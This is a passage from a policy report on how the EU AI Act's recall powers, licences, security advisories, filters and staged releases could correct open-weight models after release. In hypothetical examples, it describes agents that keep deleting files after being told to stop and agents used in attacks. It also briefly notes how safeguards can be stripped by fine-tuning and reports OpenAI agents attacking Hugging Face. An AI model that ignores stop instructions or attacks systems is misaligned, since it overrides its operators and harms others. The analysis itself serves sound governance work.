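The Commission's first formal step under these powers was to send the requests for information described earlier. According to Mondaq, besides the set on safety and monitoring, another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. These may be the same companies, in which case the two accounts disagree about what the Commission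 asked them. Neither account mentions a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a request for information doesn't establish that a company has broken any rule.

The Commission is under pressure from both sides. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI Act powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisations behind the letter wants regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. President Trump, meanwhile, has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. Requesting the withdrawal of an American or Chinese model would be a political as well as a technical decision, and the Commission may prefer to test Article 93 on something less contentious.

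### What the two words mean for a file

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. *Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Once deployers have a system, recall is any measure aiming to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

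These definitions suit a machine with a serial number. They work much better for a model that the developer runs itself than for one that other people have downloaded.

| What the definition describes | A model on the developer's own servers | A model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing further supply | The developer closes the service. | The developer can delete its own pages, but others can keep sharing copies. |
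| Return to the provider | There is nothing to return, because the model never left. | A user can send back one copy and keep another. |
| Taking out of service | The developer switches the model off. | Only the person running the copy can do this. |
| Disabling use | The developer blocks accounts or the whole service. | The developer has no access to the copy. |

A developer could try to build a remote switch into the software it distributes with the weights. But the weights are only numbers, so a user could load them with different software that lacks the switch.

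The Act's definition of recall also covers only systems that deployers have received, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers. If the same limit applied to models, a recall would not cover a hobbyist's copy. That would matter little for honest hobbyists, but a hobbyist can also share the file with others.

It is also unclear which files count as "the model". Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who lightly fine-tunes a model doesn't usually become a new provider, which suggests that the original provider's model includes many derivatives. A recall request could then cover thousands of files the provider has never seen. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would avoid this uncertainty because they would cover derivatives by default.

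### Complying with a request that nobody can fully meet

Article 93 of the EU AI Act has no exception for public weights, so the Commission can request the recall of an open-weight model. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Act doesn't specify whether a provider that does everything it can has failed to comply if copies remain in use. The power is only a few months old, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

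The provider's best argument is that the Act defines a recall by its aim. A measure "aiming to achieve" the removal of a system from service is a recall even if some people ignore it, just as a car maker has still recalled a car whose owner never brings it in. The fine also requires intention or negligence, and a company that has written to every platform and host it knows about seems to have shown neither.

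The Commission could answer that the provider chose to publish the weights, knowing it couldn't get them back. If that choice excused a provider from a recall, the companies with the least control over their models would have the weakest duties.

That complaint is reasonable, but it is mainly about the decision to release. If the provider published weights without adequately assessing the risk, it may have breached Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for that breach directly, without assuming that it could have deleted the copies afterwards. If the provider assessed the risk carefully and was still wrong, a fine for not deleting the copies would be hard to defend as proportionate, since it could not have done so.

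The Commission could avoid most of the argument by requesting specific actions. After the grid attack in the earlier example, it might ask the developer to delete the weights from every account it controls within 24 hours, send the files' hashes to the main hosting platforms, ask each known inference host to stop running the model, and report two weeks later on who had agreed. A developer could do all of this. It would clearly have failed to comply if it never contacted the platforms and hosts, but not if one of them refused to act.

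A structured dialogue could produce a similar list. The provider has an incentive to propose one, because the Commission can then declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider might also offer something a recall could not achieve, such as keeping the weights of its next model private until outside experts have tested it.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page. The model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech by as many as four speakers. On 5 September, Microsoft announced on the same page that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't describe the misuse, but it warns on the page that convincing synthetic speech can help with impersonation, fraud and disinformation.

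Copies were already circulating. According to the update log of a community copy, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft removed the project page and the models, and volunteers created a backup on 4 September. The log shows that Microsoft restored the page on 5 September without the code. On 6 September, the volunteers announced that they would release unofficial code for fine-tuning the model.

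Microsoft also changed its explanation. In an earlier version of *VibeVoice* (2025), it described the page as disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could be confident of that once strangers had the file. The later version drops the condition and records only that Microsoft removed the speech-generation code.

The withdrawal of VibeVoice was never complete, or at least didn't stay complete. In May 2026, Microsoft's project page still linked to the weights of the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version, although it listed the online demonstration as disabled. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection page on Hugging Face also lists these weights, with a download count of about 35,000. The project page's table of models omits the larger, 7-billion-parameter version. But in August 2026, a Hugging Face account called VibeVoice, separate from Microsoft's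 main account, was offering that version with instructions for running it.

Microsoft acted quickly, within about eleven days of release, and for a while ordinary users who followed the official links would have found less available. But anyone who wanted the larger model could still get it a year later. The project page gives no evidence that the withdrawal reduced the misuse that prompted it, and Microsoft would have had trouble measuring any reduction.

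None of the three laws would have required this withdrawal, because VibeVoice is far too small for them to cover. A frontier model is harder to copy. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so fewer volunteers will keep a copy. But one complete copy is enough to start distributing the model again, and every inference host that offers the model has one.

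### Asking platforms and inference hosts

Once a developer has deleted its own files, it can ask hosting platforms to remove everyone else's copies. A platform can identify exact copies by their hashes, even if they have been renamed, but it can't find altered copies this way. The developer could also send a list of known derivatives, but a popular model may have thousands, and most of their makers have probably done nothing wrong.

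Article 93 applies to providers, so a request to a developer doesn't bind the platform. The platform would decide under its own rules and any other laws that apply to it. It might be more willing to remove a version whose uploader advertises help with nerve agents than an ordinary copy shared under the original licence. The developer would also have to ask other platforms, including ModelScope in China, to remove their copies, and could do nothing about copies that people pass directly to one another.

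Inference hosts are a better target because there are far fewer of them, and each can stop running a model for all its customers within hours. This helps most with the largest models, because most people can't afford the hardware and depend on a host. Tse and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the danger from the most capable open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. If the main hosts all dropped such a model, casual misuse would fall sharply, but a criminal group that could rent its own servers would keep using it.

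A host may refuse to withdraw a model, because it earns money from the model and its customers may depend on it. If a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes and the host drops it overnight, the hospital loses a working tool because of an attack it had no part in. A developer could reduce this disruption by offering the host a replacement model at the same time, but an update reaches other people's copies only if they choose to install it.

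Hospitals and reputable hosts will usually comply with a withdrawal, but attackers won't. A withdrawal is therefore most useful when the danger comes from honest use, such as a flaw that makes an agent delete files it should keep. Against deliberate misuse, it mainly helps by making the model harder for newcomers to find.

### Ending the licence

Most licences don't let a developer make continued use of a model unlawful by ending the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, most commonly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Apache 2.0 describes its copyright licence as irrevocable, so a user who follows its few conditions can keep using and sharing the weights whatever the developer later decides. The developer can release new versions under stricter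 terms, but the original terms still apply to files already released.

Another 17.8% of the models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, such as Meta's Llama licence. Meta can end that licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the files. This gives Meta a legal claim against a company that uses Llama for surveillance, for instance, but not against a hospital that has followed the rules, so even this licence wouldn't support a general recall.

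A developer could write a licence that ends for everyone when an authority requests a recall. Businesses would be reluctant to build on a model that could suddenly become unlawful to use, and some would choose a competitor's. The licence would also be difficult to enforce. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because a training process sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, the licence may be only a contract, and somebody who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

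### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

Even an enforceable restriction has little effect if users don't know about it. Training a derivative model doesn't carry the licence over, so each person who publishes one has to state the terms again, and many don't. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the terms disappear in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*.

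They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. They then picked out 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, compression and similar changes. At each step, they checked how many descendants still showed a restriction.

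The share halved about every 1.31 steps, a fall of roughly 80% over three steps. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public records contained enough information to determine a model's status. The records were sufficient for only 38% of models after one step. The figure was higher for some of the next few steps, then dropped to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven.

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) traced licences through 880,057 models and also found people relabelling derivatives of restricted models under permissive licences. One derivative of Llama 3, for example, was wrongly marked as Apache 2.0. The problem is even worse when developers build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that they keep licences written specifically for machine learning in only 4.2% of cases.

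A missing label doesn't cancel the restriction. Xu and colleagues measured what the public records show, and they stress that legal obligations may continue after the records stop listing them. Their data also come from one platform at one time and cover restrictions on use, not clauses for ending a licence. But a recall would face the same practical problem. A hospital running a fourth-generation derivative marked Apache 2.0 could receive notice that the original licence had ended and honestly believe that the notice didn't apply to its model.

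Python software packages, which Xu and colleagues used for comparison, don't lose their restrictions in the same way. Licences became less strict over the first two steps from a package with a strict licence, then roughly levelled off. A software package normally lists the other packages it needs in machine-readable form, so anyone can trace them, but a model works without naming the model it was built from.

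Hosting platforms could make a model's derivatives easier to trace. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that copied a parent model's licence onto descendants with no label. It didn't increase the number of steps they could trace unless the platform applied it to at least half of the unlabelled models, because many of these had no labelled ancestor to copy from. A rule that required every unlabelled model to declare a licence, with a restrictive default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, it extended the traceable range from seven steps to about 20 on average, though individual runs ranged from eight to more than 30. With such records, a developer that withdrew a model could at least find the public derivatives and write to the people who made them.

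## Which other corrective measures still work?

When a developer contacts the people running its model about a problem, it needs to offer them a fix, such as a corrected version, a filter or a safer setting. Users who mean no harm but haven't noticed the problem may accept it. A criminal who uses the model to attack hospitals won't, so the developer also has to help the hospitals defend themselves.

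### Corrections designed for hosted models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew on cybersecurity practice to describe what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous. They listed five types of correction:

- blocking particular users or groups;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- filtering its outputs or removing features;
- prohibiting particular uses;
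- shutting it down.

In one imagined case, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, which makes it practical to run agents without interruption. Journalists discover that opposition groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

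O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because most of these restrictions could not be enforced on downloaded copies. Their list is still useful because whoever runs a copy can apply the same corrections to it. An inference host could carry out all five, but the original developer has to persuade the host to do so.

If a developer concludes after release that an open-weight model poses an unacceptable risk, Tse and colleagues advise that mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses", meaning steps by the hosts, platforms, product makers and others around the model. The advice is realistic, but it doesn't include a procedure for choosing among those steps.

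### Publishing a corrected version

A developer can fix a flaw by training the model further on examples of the right behaviour and publishing the new weights under a new version number. This is usually much cheaper than training a new model. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by expanding the training that follows the main run.

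Hosts and owners of private copies decide whether to install a corrected version, and an honest user may have good reasons to wait. A law firm that fine-tuned the old version on its contracts would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. The training used to fix a flaw can also change unrelated answers, so a clinic that had carefully tested the old version would have to test again.

The developer could make derivative models easier to fix by publishing the difference between the old and new weights, which makers of derivatives could try adding to their own versions. That might work for a lightly fine-tuned model, but they would need to test the result.

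No public figures seem to exist on how quickly people replace an open-weight model with a corrected version. The nearest evidence is a finding by Özcan and colleagues that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Many people evidently try new models quickly, but a download doesn't show that anybody stopped using the old one.

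The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This will probably work best if the replacement is also better at ordinary tasks, since most users care more about those than about a flaw they have never encountered.

But improvements can bring new risks. Anyone who upgraded from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 for better coding also got a model that was better at hacking. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

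When a developer releases a fixed version of a model, attackers can keep the old one, and they can probably remove the fix from the new one. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people need only minutes and dozens of examples to undo even training designed to resist tampering.

### Security advisories

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and explains what to do. Advisories are routine in open-source software. When a package's maintainer publishes one, automated tools can check it against the list of packages each project uses and warn the affected projects. Those projects then download the fixed package from a central registry.

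Suppose an open-weight model sometimes keeps deleting files after its user has told it to stop. A useful advisory would include:

- the affected version numbers and the hashes of the files;
- the conditions in which the model ignores the instruction;
- the derivatives that the developer has tested, with the results;
- the version that corrects the flaw;
- a temporary precaution, such as removing the agent's permission to delete.

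A developer can't test thousands of derivatives, but it could test the 50 most popular and mark the others as untested, so that nobody assumes they are safe.

The advisory would reach people who follow the developer's announcements, but automated tools would help much less than they do with software, because people who publish derivatives often don't name the model they started from.

A fix to a model is harder to verify than a software patch. A programmer can often confirm that a patch fixes a flaw by reading the changed lines. A corrected model might ignore an instruction to stop once in 5,000 tasks instead of once in 50, but nobody could confirm that by reading the weights. Users would have to rely on the developer's tests or run thousands of their own.

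The comparison with software is weakest for deliberate misuse. A software flaw usually endangers whoever runs the software, so that person has a reason to install the patch. The same is true of a model that deletes its owner's files. But if the flaw is that the model helps people design weapons, users who want that help will want to keep the unpatched version.

A detailed advisory could help people who want to misuse the model, so the developer should leave out the prompts that produce dangerous answers and send them privately to hosts and safety researchers. The developer has little reason to withhold details of a flaw that affects only honest users, such as misread decimal points.

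Even in software, many organisations install patches late or never. Users of open-weight models will probably be slower, because they get fewer automatic warnings and have more retesting to do.

### Filters and safer defaults

A companion filter is a separate model that checks a user's question before the main model receives it and checks the answer before the user sees it. Because the filter is separate from the main model's weights, a company can add it to a fine-tuned derivative without repeating the fine-tuning, which a corrected version would require.

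Developers can build such filters from open-weight models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a proposal from the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, gives the example of gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that OpenAI fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a policy. After an incident, a developer could publish a revised policy for this kind of filter, which would take less time than retraining the main model.

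False alarms burden the people who use the filter. If a hospital's staff ask 20,000 questions a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it will interrupt their work 200 times a day, and they may soon ask someone to turn it off.

Safer default settings take less work. The developer can change the software it distributes with the weights so that an agent has to ask before deleting anything, or so that tools stay off until the user enables them. This helps people who never look at the settings, but only when they install the new software, so a server set up a year ago would keep its old defaults until someone updated it.

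Anyone who controls a copy of the model can turn these protections off. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends them as a guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a base for product makers to build on.

Safeguards offer only limited protection against unsophisticated misuse. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a safeguard, because a more capable group can remove it and publish the result. A filter will stop someone who uses the standard package and gives up after a refusal, but not someone who searches for an uncensored version.

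### Changes by hosts and direct notices

An inference host that refuses to drop a model may agree to a smaller change. It could move customers to the corrected version, add a filter, limit requests from new accounts or disable a dangerous tool. These changes take effect whether or not customers have read an advisory. Customers can't reverse them, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves.

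Licences give developers some influence over hosts. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, that model's licence requires some companies to pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use. The requirement applies to companies that sell access to the model and, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers, so it could use the review to collect an emergency contact and ask how quickly the host can install a fix. But the clause exempts smaller hosts, and passing a review before launch doesn't oblige a host to install anything later.

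A developer can also write directly to companies it knows are running the model. Unlike a public advisory, a direct notice can reach a company that doesn't follow announcements about AI, such as the logistics company in the earlier example. In the notice, the developer should name the affected version and explain what to do that day. If the model ignores instructions to stop, the developer could ask the company to remove the agent's permission to delete files until it has installed the new version.

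The company can ignore the notice, but if the agent later deletes a crane's maintenance records and a worker is hurt, the company will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known.

The developer should first notify those running deployments where a mistake could injure someone or where one company serves many others. Notifying a firm that supplies prescription software to 400 clinics could do more good than notifying every hobbyist on a forum.

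### Warning the people who can block the harm

A developer can't make an attacker install a fix, but it can help others close the security hole the attacker is trying to exploit. This is the most promising approach to malicious use because it doesn't depend on who is running the model.

The clearest case is software, where the developer of a model that is good at finding security flaws can use it to find them first and tell the people who maintain the affected programs. My Big Plunge reports that Z.AI, working with security teams in China, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. Z.AI created a public ledger to track their disclosure.

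Fixing a flaw in a program makes it safer against any model or human attacker that would have used that flaw. However, only 53 of Z.AI's findings were public when it announced GLM-5.3, and it was still notifying the affected projects about others. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, so some projects may have had too little time. Each organisation that uses a program also has to install the fixed version.

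Someone who wants to make a modified virus may need to order DNA from a manufacturer, which provides another opportunity to intervene. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks of these orders among the ways a society can protect itself from misuse. If a developer discovers that its model can help people get a dangerous order past the checks, it should tell the manufacturers privately so that they can improve the checks. The warning won't help if an attacker finds a company that doesn't check orders.

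After the grid attack in the earlier example, the developer could work with the first grid operator to describe the agent's commands to other operators, who could then block those commands or watch for them. This would give the other operators a better chance of stopping the agent, though it might use different commands next time.

Developers can also send these warnings through the authorities. Under the EU's Code, an incident report should include recommendations, so a developer that doesn't know whom to contact at a power company or DNA manufacturer can use the report to ask the AI Office to pass on a warning.

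### Delaying or restricting the next release

A developer can delay its next model, offer it only through its own service or publish a less capable version. Each option avoids giving attackers a better model, though none affects the copies already in circulation. The UK AI Security Institute regards keeping a high-risk system's weights private as a strong defence against many of the risks of release.

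The developer can also use the delay to remove harmful material from the model's training data. If a model has never learned a dangerous subject, removing its refusals won't give an attacker that knowledge. According to the institute, its research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering the data this way could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as adding safeguards after training.

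That result may not apply to every model or every danger. Casper and colleagues cite research in which one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also say it is an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive cybersecurity, because both rely on much of the same knowledge. A user can supply the missing information through a search tool. Filtering therefore looks more promising for specialised knowledge about biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

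Competitors limit what a delay can achieve. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If one developer waits half a year, another may publish a comparable model in the meantime. The delay still gives defenders time to prepare, but the first developer can't control how much time they get.

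### How much use would a fix reach?

Suppose a developer publishes a corrected version of a model. The figures below are invented, since nobody seems to have published real ones.

| Where the model runs | Share of all use | Share of that use moved to the fix | Corrected, as a share of all use | Uncorrected, as a share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
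| Inference hosts | 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Private copies | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 76% | 24% |

The 30% adoption rate for private copies is based on assumed rates of 50% for unmodified models and 10% for derivatives, with each making up half of private use. The fix reaches about three-quarters of all use. If the remaining hosts also switched, the total would rise to 86%. Doubling adoption among private copies would raise it only to 82%. In this example, the developer should contact the remaining hosts before running a campaign for private users.

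The result looks very different for malicious use. Suppose that of 1,000 malicious requests a day, 50 go to the developer's service, 150 to hosts and 800 to private copies. If the same proportion of hosted requests goes to the corrected version, the fix reaches all 50 requests on the developer's service and 120 at hosts. It reaches none on private copies, because their owners don't want it. That leaves 830 requests, or 83%, on the old version.

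Better adoption by honest users wouldn't reduce that number. The 170 malicious requests that reach the corrected version may still succeed, and the people behind them can move to uncorrected copies. The number of requests is also a poor measure of harm, because a single uncorrected copy could be enough to attack a power grid. A developer that tells a regulator its fix has reached 76% of use should therefore also estimate how many of the remaining users are careless and how many are malicious, or say that it doesn't know.

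### Does open release speed up repair?

Supporters of open weights argue that many independent people will find and repair problems faster than one company can. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, compares open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Many of them would profit from wider use of open models, but the argument is plausible.

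There is evidence that open weights help people find flaws. Thinking Machines credits access to weights with the discovery that a model's refusals can depend heavily on the first few words of its answer. A researcher who could see only a chatbot's replies would have struggled to establish this. Developers can use such findings to build stronger safeguards.

Open models have also helped people repair other systems. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Stack's *For Z.ai's GLM-5.3, post-training is all you need* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, because government restrictions prevented it from using Anthropic's newest models. Hugging Face could use the open model without waiting for a closed provider's permission.

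None of this shows that people repair open-weight models themselves faster than companies repair closed ones. A company that runs its own model can install a fix for everyone in an afternoon, even if it learned of the flaw late. A volunteer may publish a better fix for an open model on the same day, but users still have to hear about it, trust a stranger's file and install it. If several volunteers publish different fixes, users also have to choose between them. Tse and colleagues accept that openness can help people find and fix flaws sooner, but only if the people around the model are skilled and coordinated enough to act on what they find.

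The same access also helps attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, although it also signed the open letter. The article adds that early tests of other open-weight models suggest the threat may be overstated.

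Open release probably helps people find flaws faster, and it gives defenders tools that nobody can switch off. It is much less likely to get fixes to every user sooner.

### Preparing before the weights are public

A developer has the most options while the model runs only on the developer's own servers. In a staged release, where the weights are published last, all five of O'Brien and colleagues' corrections still work during the earlier stages.

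Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, to test and strengthen its safety controls. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms that Z.AI released the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

That is enough time to discover and correct an obvious flaw, but probably not enough to discover a mistake that happens once in 100,000 prescriptions or one that appears only after companies have fine-tuned the model.

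In a July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines suggests a stage that could catch some of those later problems. Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights, so the developer can see how the changes affect the model and can still withdraw access. For instance, a law firm's fine-tuning might reveal that the model loses its safeguards when it learns to draft contracts. The developer could then correct the model before anyone else has a permanent copy.

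Under the proposal, each step toward publishing the weights depends on evidence about the model and on whether defenders are ready, so publication isn't automatic. Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence should be enough or when a release should stop, and it plans to publish more detailed criteria. Without them, a company under commercial pressure could complete every stage on schedule and learn very little.

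As a simpler preparation, the developer should identify each file it publishes with a version number and a hash. A name such as "GLM-5.3" isn't precise enough for an advisory, because it can refer to the official files or to the compressed versions that ilsoftware.it also describes. The developer should also ask makers of derivatives to record the parent's identifier in the settings file, and hosts could include the identifier with every answer. A planted fingerprint might help when someone has removed this information, but for honest users a written identifier is easier to check.

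The developer also needs a contact list of hosts, product makers and other deployers. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a Hugging Face demonstration page that isn't Z.AI's own, reproduces the programme's application form using the site's gated access feature. Applicants have to log in, and somebody reviews each request before granting access. For public weights, a developer could use a simpler version that asks only for an email address and whether the person wants safety notices.

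Some people will give false addresses, and anyone who gets the file from a friend will never see the form, so a voluntary list will mostly contain careful users. The developer can improve the list by adding the main hosts and the makers of popular derivatives, with a named person at each who can install a fix outside office hours. The developer should send these contacts a test message before the weights are public, because a host's emergency address might go unread at weekends.
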